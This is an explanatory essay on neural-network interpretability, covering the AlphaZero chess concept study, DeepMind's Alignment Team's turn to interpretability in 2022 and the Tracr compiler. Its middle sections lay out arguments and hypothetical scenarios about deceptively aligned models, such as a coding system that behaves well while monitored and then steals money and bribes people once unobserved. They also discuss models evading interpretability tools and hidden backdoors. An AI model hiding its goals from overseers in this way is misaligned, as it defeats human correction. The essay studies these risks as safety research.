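Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave took part in the test. Each player first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

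| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, one of them by a single puzzle. The final puzzles may have been easier. The gain could also partly come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, because the study had no comparison group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero games. The student networks did have such a comparison, so the evidence that a network can learn these concepts is stronger than the evidence that people can.

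The puzzles make the results easier to believe. In one, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 so that Black would attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. The grandmaster had wanted to go to e3 immediately. The detour leaves Black's king slightly weaker, and in one variation White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same queen sacrifice loses. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the initial puzzles on this concept, then found it in two of the four new ones.

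Provoking a pawn move like this is familiar to strong players, and the researchers found the concept was related to Stockfish's measure of space. The grandmaster was surprised by how AlphaZero combined known ideas. This fits the researchers' suggestion that AlphaZero differs from people partly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. The distinction between human concepts and new ones may therefore be less sharp than the novelty filter implies.

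The paper also reports a direct test of whether AlphaZero uses a concept. The researchers added some of the concept's direction to the network's activations and gave it puzzles on that strategic theme. It solved more of them, and the gain was largest for the directions that had best predicted new examples. But the researchers ran this test on labelled human themes, not on the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters.

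### Which claims hold for which concepts

It is well established that probes of AlphaZero can predict many of the concepts on the original list, including check, queen captures, mate threats and Stockfish's total score. They fail to predict some others, especially ones about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop.

The evidence that these networks represent human concepts is strongest for simple, precise concepts. AlphaZero's factors for possible moves, Leela's heads for different pieces and the Hex network's map of neighbouring cells all match something a person can check exactly. The evidence is much weaker for king safety and threats as Stockfish defines them.

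The clearest evidence that a chess network uses such concepts comes from Leela, for piece movement and future moves in difficult tactical puzzles. In AlphaZero, the best evidence is for the strategic themes that Schut and colleagues amplified. For king safety and mobility, the evidence is still their correlation with AlphaZero's evaluations and Kramnik's reading of its games. AlphaZero quite likely uses something close to both concepts, but the probes do not show that it does.

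## Was the AlphaZero study safety research?

McGrath and colleagues did not present the AlphaZero study as safety research. They wanted to know whether people could understand a self-taught network at all. Neither the preprint nor the *PNAS* version mentions misaligned AI or catastrophic risk in its introduction or conclusion. But McGrath worked on DeepMind's safety team, and some alignment researchers thought the result mattered for alignment.

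### The reasons in the two versions

The preprint's abstract gives the reason closest to safety. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* argues that if the representations of strong networks had nothing in common with human concepts, people would struggle to understand faithful explanations of the networks' decisions, which would limit what interpretability could achieve. A faithful explanation describes what the network actually computed. Suppose AlphaZero gives up a rook because of a pattern that chess players have no word for. An explanation in terms of king safety would be easy to follow but wrong, and a correct one would mean little to the reader.

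According to the preprint's introduction, AlphaZero was also a good subject because it had learned without human data, and people might be able to learn from it because it played better than they did.

The *PNAS* version begins with Alan Turing's prediction of a chess machine that would learn from its own experience. McGrath and colleagues then ask what such a system has learned, whether it must be opaque because it developed without human input, and whether its training can help explain human progress in chess. They conclude that researchers should now expect to find understandable concepts in a broader range of systems, and end by asking whether people can also learn something new from the network.

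The wording moved slightly further from safety between the two versions. The November 2021 abstract called AlphaZero "superhuman", which the August 2022 revision changed to "sophisticated". The *PNAS* abstract also dropped the sentence about faithful explanations. These may be ordinary edits for a general scientific journal, but they removed the two phrases a reader worried about overseeing advanced AI was most likely to notice.

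Faithful explanations also have uses unrelated to catastrophic risk. The *PNAS* version mentions that researchers had already used concept-based explanations in science and medicine. ChessBase, which introduced the study to chess players the day after the preprint appeared, described it as an exploration of what chess can teach us about AI and vice versa.

### The people behind it

McGrath was at DeepMind from 2019 to 2023. In an interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath recalled moving towards machine learning from a PhD in applied mathematics and statistics, joining DeepMind "in the safety team", and falling in love with interpretability research there. Interpretability had long been unfashionable, McGrath said, and some people believed that models contained nothing meaningful, or nothing that anyone could find. The chess study makes sense as a response to that doubt,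 which would be hard to maintain if human concepts turned up in a network that had never seen human data.

Most of the other authors worked outside DeepMind's safety team. Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and Hassabis were at DeepMind and had already studied chess variants with Kramnik. Andrei Kapishnikov, Adam Pearce and Been Kim worked at Google Brain, then a separate AI laboratory within Google. Kim had led the development of concept activation vectors, a method in which researchers define a concept by a set of examples and look for a matching direction in a network's activations. The AlphaZero probes were based on this method. Martin Wattenberg, of Harvard and Google, joined as an author for the *PNAS* version. Neither the chess research nor Kim's method came from the safety team.

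McGrath could have presented the work as safety research. A technical report on grass and sand mazes, which McGrath co-wrote the same year, had a safety label in both its title and its affiliation, but the chess paper lists McGrath's affiliation only as DeepMind. This is most likely because the chess project belonged to a group with broader interests, but none of the authors has explained the difference.

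### What alignment researchers made of it

Soon after the preprint came out, someone shared it on LessWrong, a forum read by many alignment researchers, in a post also called *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. In the comments, a reader named Zac summarized the paper's question as whether neural networks learn concepts that people can understand, and added that a yes would be good news for interpretability "(and alignment)". One of the paper's authors replied that this point had motivated the work.

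This is the most direct link any author made between the study and alignment. It is fairly weak, because Zac's point was mainly about concepts, with alignment in brackets, and the author went on to talk only about testing interpretability in more challenging domains. The author also said the paper didn't contain much interpretability and called it "meta-interpretability", a study of whether interpretability should be possible in principle.

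Another commenter thought the result could be read optimistically or pessimistically. The network had many interpretable concepts, but the commenter would have been shocked to find none, since people invented chess, have studied it for centuries and still often choose the same moves as AlphaZero. Most of the patterns found without labels were hard to interpret, and even the successful probes left a good deal unexplained. The commenter saw little reason to expect a stronger network to be easier to understand.

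The same commenter raised two safety concerns. The first was that an analysis that leaves part of the network unexplained could easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Security research had shown that changing a single parameter can be enough to plant one. The second was that the study used positions from ordinary games, which reveal little about how the network would behave if an opponent deliberately searched for its weaknesses.

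A second person who shared the preprint on the forum became moderately more optimistic about interpretability in general. Their reservation was that the probes needed concepts written in code, which would be hard to supply in domains fuzzier than chess.

A year later, Ulisse Mini (2022), in *[ASoT] Natural abstractions and AlphaZero*, connected the study to the natural abstractions hypothesis, which was popular among alignment researchers. According to this hypothesis, very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts because those concepts are good summaries of the world they share. If this is true, an advanced AI system may already have concepts close to ours, and translating between the two would take people less work. Mini was impressed that AlphaZero had learned fairly interpretable abstractions without human data.

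The study fits the hypothesis, but chess is a favourable case. The game has only 64 squares and a short list of rules, and both people and AlphaZero play to win. It is much less certain that an AI system and a person would share a concept like honesty or harm.

### Why shared concepts could matter for oversight

The study still arguably matters for safety, whatever its authors intended. Someone overseeing a system that is better than they are at a task cannot judge its decisions by working out the right answer independently, so they have to rely partly on the system's reasons. To check those reasons, they need an explanation that is faithful and uses concepts they understand or can learn. Without such an explanation, looking inside the network will not help them, however good their tools are.

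AlphaZero taught itself to play and was stronger than any person, so it was a good system for testing whether such explanations are possible. Schut and colleagues later made the related point that teaching people a machine's new concepts requires a common language between humans and AI.

How much a positive result should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was anyway. Suppose someone gives even odds to the view that people will be able to understand the concepts of most superhuman systems. If that view is right, they think a study of chess has a 95% chance of finding human concepts. If it is wrong, they still think the chance is 80%, because chess is an easy case. After a positive result, their probability that the view is right becomes

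0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54,

up from 0.50. A negative result would have given 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20. These numbers are invented, but they show why the study could be worth doing even though its outcome was mildly encouraging at best. Failure in such a favourable case would have been very bad news for anyone hoping to oversee AI systems by reading their internal reasoning.

Understanding some of a system's concepts is also much easier than understanding all of them. Six months before the preprint, the alignment researcher Daniel Filan had challenged people in *Challenge* (2021) to understand everything the best Go program has learned about Go. Filan argued that building safe human-level AI would require understanding what neural networks compute, and that Go would be a concrete place to start. Someone who succeeded should be able to predict, without running the program, how it would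 respond to a new strategy, and to write a program that plays the same way without copying the network's parameters.

Many readers doubted that this was possible. One commenter on *Challenge* suggested that much of a Go program's knowledge might be something like a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, with no shorter description. Others pointed to chess endgame tables, which list the best result for every position with only a few pieces but contain nothing a player would recognize as a reason. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed the easier goal of building a system that could answer any question about the program's knowledge, so that nobody would have to hold all of it in their head.

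The AlphaZero study was far from meeting either version, since its human concepts did little to explain the network's later layers.

### What a chess network leaves out

Two differences between AlphaZero and the systems that worry alignment researchers also complicate the case for relevance. The first is that chess came with a ready list of concepts and an easy way to judge success. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because centuries of study give a good idea of what people already know, and because Elo ratings measure how well both people and machines play. Someone looking for signs of deception would have neither advantage.

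The other difference is that AlphaZero has no incentive to mislead anyone. Its input contains nothing about its developers or whether they are testing it, and researchers know its goal in advance. The study could therefore test whether researchers can find chess knowledge in a network, but not whether they can find a hidden goal.

This second difference is central to *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) arranges interpretability problems into eight levels of increasing difficulty. The first is to understand most of the important parts of a trained model, and the second is to understand how they develop during training. Hubinger calls these best-case problems, because researchers may begin with whatever parts are easiest to understand. A worst-case problem is to establish whether something exists anywhere in the model, and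 the hardest levels require doing this for a model that is actively trying to look aligned.

The AlphaZero study belongs near the bottom of this tree, as a partial step towards the first two levels. It located some concepts and showed when they appeared. Hubinger's main example of progress on the second level is a sudden change that occurs when language models learn to continue repeated patterns. McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's rapid learning of openings to a change of this kind.

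Hubinger considers the lower levels necessary for the higher ones but says that solving the first doesn't guarantee that deception will be detected. The deception might be in the parts nobody has understood, or in the way the understood parts interact. A model that knew about interpretability tools might also make itself harder to catch by thinking about deception very rarely. A failed probe of AlphaZero is ambiguous even without deliberate concealment, which might be another reason for a probe to fail in a deceptive model.

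Better tools would not remove every risk either. The LessWrong commenter who called the result half full or half empty pointed out that a system can understand human concepts and still not care about people. Humans know a lot about what pigs like and still eat them. Such a system could have bad aims even if shared concepts would make those aims easier to discover.

### Purpose, setting and later use

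The stated purpose of the AlphaZero study was basic research on interpretability and chess. The concern about faithful explanations is relevant to safety, but the paper does not connect it to misaligned systems, and the author who answered Zac online did so only in passing. The study therefore does not have a safety framing in the sense used here.

The AlphaZero study's institutional setting was closer to safety research than its text was. The lead author belonged to the safety team and had first encountered interpretability there, so the team's interests probably had some influence on the project. That does not make the whole collaboration a safety project, since most of the authors had come to it through chess or through interpretability research at Google.

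Alignment researchers later used the result mainly as encouragement and as an example. Mini treated it as evidence about shared abstractions. The training organization BlueDot included the study as an optional reading in *Unit 6*, on interpretability, of its 2023 alignment course. BlueDot suggested it to less technical readers because its first two sections are, in BlueDot's view, a useful review of the field.

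## Why did the alignment team take up interpretability in 2022?

DeepMind's Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, took up interpretability mainly because behavioural tests cannot reliably detect deceptive alignment. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had also recently published research that made understanding the insides of language models look more feasible. By May 2022 two of the team's projects tried to work out what happens inside networks, and the team had to explain how every project it started would make AI safer, which the AlphaZero researchers had not had to do for their study.

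### The two teams and their projects

On 13 May 2022 Shah and Geoffrey Irving advertised jobs on two teams concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Shah's Alignment Team generated approaches to alignment, and Irving's Scalable Alignment Team tried to make the most promising ones work on the largest models. That August, Victoria Krakovna put the teams' combined full-time staff at about 20 to 25.

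The Alignment Team ran many small projects at once. Its members mostly used conceptual arguments to judge whether a technique would still work on much more capable systems, which let them move quickly but gave them less empirical feedback. The Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, larger projects, mainly on large language models, and was hiring cognitive scientists to run experiments with human judges.

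People on the Alignment Team could work on almost anything if they persuaded enough colleagues to join and persuaded their manager that it would do about as much as the alternatives to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Each new project also needed a theory of change, an account of how the work would reduce that risk. Shah and Irving wanted to avoid conceptual projects that were interesting but never connected with the situations they were worried about.

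An interpretability project on this team therefore had a safety framing from the start, unlike the chess study. The rule ensured that somebody had made the argument, but not that it was good. Shah and Irving did not publish a theory of change for each project, but team members explained much of their reasoning in papers and posts later that year.

The advertisement listed seven current projects. Three were primarily conceptual, such as comparing ways to divide up the alignment problem. The other four were primarily empirical:

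- creating examples of inner alignment failure, where a system learns the wrong goal
- explaining grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right
- developing tools to understand how large language models work, "along similar lines as Anthropic's work"
- testing process-based feedback, which rewards a system for how it reaches an answer and not just for the answer

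Six months earlier, Shah had described the team's work to the Future of Life Institute without mentioning interpretability. He and Irving now wrote that the team had moved away from some of its older topics over the past year. In August 2022, Shah listed mechanistic interpretability among the subjects the two teams had worked on since he joined in late 2020, with the note "unpublished so far". He also said that the safety teams had no unified agenda.

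The grokking project also studied what happens inside a network, though its connection to catastrophe is less obvious. The team likely pursued it because a network that changes how it solves a problem late in training could pass a safety check and then become a different kind of system.

### Anthropic's work on transformers

As of 2021, the most impressive examples of mechanistic interpretability had come from image networks. That December, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to the transformers behind language models. Chris Olah, who had previously led interpretability research at OpenAI, was a co-author.

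Their framework uses the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream. Take a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, and hold fixed which tokens each head looks at. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ stand for what the two layers compute, the model turns its input *x* into

(1 + *A*₂)(1 + *A*₁)*x* = *x* + *A*₁*x* + *A*₂*x* + *A*₂*A*₁*x*.

Each term is a path through the model. The input can go straight to the output, pass through either layer alone, or pass through both, and researchers can study each path separately.

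An attention head also splits into two parts. One uses a learned table of weights *M* to compute a score, *x*ᵢ·*Mx*ⱼ, for how strongly token *i* should draw on an earlier token *j*. The other uses a second table *N* to determine what information, *Nx*ⱼ, the head moves from *j* to *i*. A researcher can read *M* to find out which tokens a head draws on and *N* to find out what it copies from them.

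The best-known discovery was the induction head, which continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose a passage mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. A head in the first layer has already added information to the numbers for "Lovelace" indicating that the previous token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the next layer uses that information to locate "Lovelace" and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The mechanism works even for names that weren't in the model's training data, because the heads only match and copy tokens.

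*[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) points out that these results came from tiny models with only attention layers, but calls the framework the foundation for the mechanistic interpretability that followed. In March 2022 Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads might account for much of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They had direct causal evidence for small models and mostly correlational evidence for large ones.

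This research strongly impressed at least one member of the Alignment Team. In an overview of alignment research that June, Krakovna cited induction heads as an explanation of how transformers adapt to a new context. She also cited work by other researchers who had located specific facts in a GPT model and changed them by editing a small set of weights. The same general approach had worked on both image networks and transformers, despite their very different designs. This made Krakovna more optimistic about understanding advanced systems with designs that nobody had invented yet.

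Anthropic clearly influenced the choice of method, since Shah and Irving named the company as the example they were following. Its influence on the decision to do interpretability at all is harder to judge, because Tom McGrath and Vladimir Mikulik had already studied the insides of networks as safety researchers at DeepMind, and the unpublished work may have begun before Anthropic's first paper.

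### Explanations that match a model's reasoning

The Scalable Alignment Team had its own reason for wanting to see inside models. Developers usually train a language model on text and then fine-tune it with human judgements of its answers. If the judges also read the model's explanations, fine-tuning rewards convincing explanations, whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer.

Suppose a model approves a code change because it looks like earlier changes that reviewers accepted, then writes a careful explanation of why each new function is secure. A judge who finds no mistake in the explanation will reward the model, although the security argument played no part in its decision. The next change may look just as familiar but contain a serious flaw. This can happen even if the model has no hidden aim.

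Irving's team planned to deal with the problem by giving human judges more help, making sure that explanations matched the model's real reasoning, and red teaming, which means deliberately searching for situations in which the model fails. A leading proposal for helping judges was debate, in which two AI systems argue for and against an answer and a person decides which is right. To match explanations with reasoning, the team could either get models to reason openly or recover their reasoning with interpretability and related methods.

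The team did not think debate, interpretability or red teaming would be enough by itself. Debate could reward clever rationalizations if nobody checked them against the model's reasoning. Even perfect access to that reasoning would not be enough, because a full record might run to terabytes, or grow exponentially if the model used sophisticated shortcuts, and no person could read it without help. Judges with both debate and interpretability could still miss rare failures, so the team also wanted red teaming. But red teaming needs a definition of failure, which the team needed the other two methods to provide.

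This plan included adding interpretability to human supervision if good tools became available. The Scalable Alignment Team worked mainly on getting models to criticize themselves and each other, while the Alignment Team was trying to build the interpretability tools.

In the AlphaZero preprint, McGrath and colleagues worried that people might not understand a faithful explanation of a strong network's decisions. Irving's team had a similar worry, but about explanations that people would understand and that would be false.

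### The argument from deception

The Alignment Team concentrated on the narrower problem of preventing failures of intent alignment, which it defined as cases where an AI system *knowingly* acts against its designers' wishes. An observer can often tell from behaviour that a system did something its designers did not want, but whether it did so knowingly depends on what information the system had and how it used that information. The definition itself therefore gives a reason to study the system's internals.

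The full argument has five steps:

1. Training selects models by their outputs. If two models give the same outputs on the training data, they get the same score.
2. One of those models may have an aim that its designers did not intend.
3. If that model is capable enough to know that people will correct it or shut it down for acting on this aim, it has a reason to behave as they want for as long as they could stop it.
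4. Good behaviour under observation is then equally likely from an aligned model and a deceptive one, so it cannot tell people which of the two they have.
5. The two models must still differ in how they compute their outputs, so evidence from the inside might distinguish them.

The team made this argument most carefully in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, October 2022), which examined how the first two steps can happen even if the training reward is exactly right. Training looks for weights *θ* with a high score *s*(*f*_*θ*, *D*), where *f*_*θ* is the function that the network computes and *D* is the training data. Two sets of weights, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂, can both score well on *D* but behave differently on new data. Which of them training finds depends on chance and on what kinds of solution the network tends to learn.

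The researchers had real examples of this. In one, an agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following its partner, even though it could observe the penalties it received. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it had learned to follow its partner rather than find the right order.

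DeepMind's language model Gopher made a similar mistake in arithmetic. The researchers gave it ten examples of asking a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluating an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

These examples support the first two steps, but the agents were not hiding anything. For the later steps, the paper uses hypothetical cases. In one, a company trains a system to write software and rewards it when programmers approve its changes. The system's real aim is to get people to click the "merge" button, and while it is weak, the best way to do that is to write useful code. Once it learns that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down for bad behaviour, it waits until it can act unnoticed, then steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues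 expected that this story would not happen as written, but knew of no technical reason that ruled out such a catastrophe.

The alignment team considered several remedies that do not require looking inside a model. One is more varied training data. In a simple game, an agent trained on episodes of 25 steps learned to collect shields against monsters and kept collecting them after all the monsters were gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps did not make this mistake, because its training included periods without monsters. But someone has to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter, and no training set can include every way the world might later change. Another remedy is to keep several models that fit the data and ask a person whenever the models disagree, but this could make a system too cautious to be useful.

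Interpretability appealed to Shah and colleagues because deception gives it something specific to look for. A deceptive model must in some sense know that its designers would object to what it is doing, or it would have no reason to hide its behaviour. If a tool could find that knowledge, developers could penalize the deception during training and favour models that give good answers for good reasons. The paper cautions that the resulting model might deceive the interpretability tools too.

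Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has produced a deceptive model. If it passes every behavioural test, and a deceptive model would certainly have passed them too, the probability is still 10%. Now suppose an internal test catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones. If the model passes, the probability of deception becomes

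(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.012,

or about 1.2%. A test doesn't have to be perfect to be very useful. But it does have to work on models that are trying to hide something, and in 2022 nobody had such a model to test it on.

The argument also does not establish how likely deception is. Shah and colleagues had designed many of their examples to make goals go wrong, so they warned that the examples were weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said there was no particularly compelling argument that AI systems would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but he thought it was plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it.

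Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) presented the argument to a wider audience in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a post on DeepMind's website. They contrasted an intended model with a deceptive one that behaves identically in training. They said the team was actively working on two of the approaches suggested in the accompanying paper, mechanistic interpretability and the use of AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems.

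### An older case for looking inside

Alignment researchers had already discussed the value of interpretability for years. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 account of Olah's thinking by another researcher, put auditing first among interpretability's benefits. Developers could examine what a system had learned before releasing it, and start again if they found something dangerous. Olah also hoped that developers would eventually design systems deliberately, understanding why they worked, and give feedback on a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

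According to the 2019 account, auditing could help a lot as long as the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools. The claim therefore applied most clearly to ordinary mistakes, such as a classifier relying on the wrong feature. The Alignment Team's argument depended on the harder case of a deceptive model. Nothing in such a model's behaviour would reveal the problem, so the team had a stronger reason to want interpretability, but it also needed much better tools.

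### What the team expected to go wrong

*DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, which Krakovna posted under the username Vika (2022), collects team members' posts on how AI might cause a catastrophe and what could prevent it. On 1 November, eight team members, including Shah, Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, published a review of such threat models and a summary called *Clarifying AI X-risk*.

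The team's main threat model combined two ways a system could acquire the wrong aim. In specification gaming, designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the error. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is right but the system learns a different aim from it, like the agent that followed its partner. In either case, a capable system might then seek power, because power is useful for almost any aim. Better rewards would address only the first cause. Interpretability could in principle help with both, because a tool that reveals a system's aim would not depend on how the system acquired it.

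Later that month Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Shah considered what would happen if AI capabilities increased very quickly, a scenario known as the sharp left turn. Alignment methods that had worked before might then fail, and people might be unable to intervene. The most promising plan they knew of was to find a model with good goals before the increase began, in the hope that it would keep those goals as it became more capable.

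Their plan specified what developers should do at each point in the search for such a model:

- If a model understands its own situation but does not yet have goals, start again.
- If it has bad goals, or shows early signs of deceptive alignment, start again.
- If its capabilities are about to jump and it doesn't have good goals, start again.
- If it has good goals but does not understand its situation, train it to understand.

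The order matters because a model with bad goals that understands its situation has a reason to hide them. Each of these decisions depends on knowing a model's goals or what it understands, possibly before its behaviour gives any clear sign. The plan therefore requires something like interpretability to work before the dangerous systems exist, because a tool that became reliable a year later could not help choose the model.

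### Doubts within the team

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which Krakovna posted in August 2022, is the fullest evidence of what the team thought about these difficulties. Eight members responded anonymously to a list of 43 arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that advanced AI will very probably kill everyone. Krakovna put the team's estimate of the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 50%.

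Yudkowsky argued that nobody can rely on an AI system's behaviour to find out what it wants to hide. Three of the four people whose comments on this were published agreed, at least for highly intelligent systems, while the fourth said it depended on how well the system understood its situation. One of those who agreed added that people with interpretability tools would not have to rely on behaviour alone. Another thought there was still no good way to look inside a system and check what it wanted.

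The team was more divided over the claim that developers have no general way to give a system particular inner properties, or to verify that it has them. Two people mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability could address this. Another agreed, at least for now, because existing interpretability and the theory of what it means to have a goal both seemed inadequate. The three had similar views of current tools and differed mainly over what future tools might do.

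#### Would the tools arrive in time?

Yudkowsky argued that people have no idea what is going on inside large networks. Most of those who commented agreed that this was true at the time. One said the field had made more progress than they had expected in 2017 but was still far from understanding most of what happens in a network. Another thought understanding could improve and was mainly unsure whether it would do so in time. A third thought people knew a little and was unsure whether they would later know more or less.

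Olah had given a more hopeful answer in 2019. He compared full interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The code might be as long as an operating system's, but people could understand it if they put in the work. He also expected models to become easier to understand as they improved, because stronger models have room for clear concepts in place of the confused ones that weak models rely on. He expected this trend to reverse somewhere around human level, as the concepts became alien to people. On this view, interpretability should be useful up to AGI but perhaps not far beyond it.

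Survey respondents ranged from agreeing to disagreeing with the claim that advanced AI would think in a completely alien way. The person who disagreed thought different minds would probably arrive at the same natural abstractions, a hypothesis Ulisse Mini had connected with AlphaZero. The AlphaZero results gave some support to both sides, because the probes found many human concepts but left much of the later layers unexplained.

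Doubts about fully understanding models have since grown at DeepMind. Nanda, who by then led the company's interpretability team, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) why the team had replaced its ambitious plans for reverse engineering with methods it could test on current models.

#### Would detection be enough?

Yudkowsky's next objection was that finding out a moderately capable system is planning to kill people does not tell anyone how to build a more capable one that isn't. All four team members who commented mostly agreed, but none concluded that interpretability would be useless. One hoped people would use it to supervise training so that such a system would never arise. Two others thought it would help people cooperate or change their minds, because clear proof that an existing prototype was trying to kill people would transform the debate among AI companies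 and researchers.

This second use was especially relevant to DeepMind's safety researchers. When a reader asked whether they could stop dangerous projects, the answer was that they could make recommendations but could not shut a project down, so they would need evidence that persuaded other people. A few suspicious activations would probably not be enough, so this use might require a much fuller explanation than deciding to retrain a model would.

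#### Would training against the tools make them useless?

If developers penalize a model whenever a tool detects a bad thought, they encourage it either to stop having such thoughts or to have them in a form the tool cannot detect. One team member called this an important point to be careful about. Another said Yudkowsky was wrong to imply that the result would definitely be a deceptive model, when it might just as well be an aligned one. A third was unsure how much of a problem it would be in practice.

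In the earlier example, the internal test caught 90% of deceptive models and reduced the probability of deception from 10% to 1.2%. Suppose developers train against the test until it catches only 10% of them. A model that passes now has a

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.095,

or 9.5%, probability of being deceptive, if training has not made deception itself any rarer. The test has become almost worthless, and its results look exactly as reassuring as before. If training really does reduce the number of deceptive models, the result could be much better, which is why the disagreement could not be settled by argument alone.

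The team concluded from the survey that its interpretability plans should include continuing and expanding the work on mechanistic interpretability and process-based feedback, and running experiments to test to what extent more capable systems evolve to escape detection. Krakovna warned that the ratings were hard to interpret because people often agreed with a statement but not with its implications for risk. In a later review, Krakovna wrote that the team was working on basically everything it had listed.

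Experiments of this kind need a case where somebody already knows the right answer. Olah's team at OpenAI had used an "auditing game" to create one. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and another had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The game tests whether a tool can find one planted fault, but not whether an explanation of the whole network is correct, because the researcher who planted the fault does not know how the rest of the network works either.

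## What did Tracr, the alignment team's compiler, make possible?

Tracr, which researchers on DeepMind's Alignment Team released in January 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. People therefore know the network's complete algorithm before they study it, and they can test an interpretability method by comparing its result with the program. This comparison can cover the whole network, rather than one planted fault as in the auditing game.

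Suppose a method indicates that a trained language model stores the capital of France in its twelfth layer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Tracr* that no trusted procedure exists for checking such a claim, because what people know about the mechanism usually comes only from the explanation they are trying to test. Researchers had instead combined many separate experiments. This takes so much work that they had tried many methods only on toy models or on a handful of circuits, which are sets of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

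The first version of the paper had five authors: David Lindner, János Kramár, Matthew Rahtz, McGrath and Mikulik. Mikulik had the idea, and Lindner, who was based at ETH Zurich, led the project at DeepMind. McGrath and Mikulik, who had already written two safety papers together, advised on the research direction. Krakovna helped with early experiments, and Irving and Olah are among those thanked for discussions or comments.

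Despite these names, the paper makes no safety argument. Its opening says only that understanding how models make decisions is crucial because the models are becoming more capable and more widely used. The Alignment Team required a theory of change for every new project, so its members had presumably discussed how a compiler would help prevent a catastrophe, but they left that reasoning out of the paper.

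### A programming language for transformers

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to describe what transformers can compute. Its basic unit is the sequence operation, which turns an input into a list with one value per token. If each letter of "hello" is a token, the operation *tokens* gives h, e, l, l, o, and *indices* gives the positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. An elementwise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, 3 × *indices* gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

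Two further operations, select and aggregate, move information between tokens. Together they correspond to an attention head. Select compares two lists and marks the pairs that meet a condition. In an example from the paper, the first list is [0, 1, 2], the second is [1, 0, 2], and the condition is that the first value is smaller than the second:

| Second list | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
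| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Aggregate takes a third list, here [10, 20, 30], and averages the values that each row selects. The first row selects only 10. The second selects nothing, which gives 0. The third selects 10 and 20, whose average is 15. The result is [10, 0, 15].

A real attention head must always attend to some token, because its weights add up to 1. Lindner and colleagues therefore start every input with a special token that receives the head's attention when no other token is selected. A selected token gets a score of 1, an unselected token 0 and the special token ½. The compiler multiplies these scores by 100, and the head weights each token in proportion to *e* raised to its scaled score. If three tokens are selected, each gets almost exactly a third of the weight, because *e*¹⁰⁰ is vastly larger than *e*⁵⁰. If none is selected, the special token gets nearly all the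 weight, because *e*⁵⁰ is vastly larger than *e*⁰.

### From program to weights

The paper's main example calculates, at each token, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of which operations depend on which. Here *is_x* depends on the tokens, and *frac_prevs* depends on *is_x* and the positions.
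2. List the values that each operation can produce. If inputs have at most three tokens, *is_x* can be 0 or 1, and *frac_prevs* can be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. Translate each operation separately into a network component. The test for "x" becomes an MLP, and the select and aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the components to layers. The head needs the result of the MLP, but a transformer starts with an attention layer, so the first attention layer has to stay idle.
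5. Assemble the components in an intermediate language called craft, which gives every variable its own labelled dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Convert the result into the weights of a standard GPT-like transformer.

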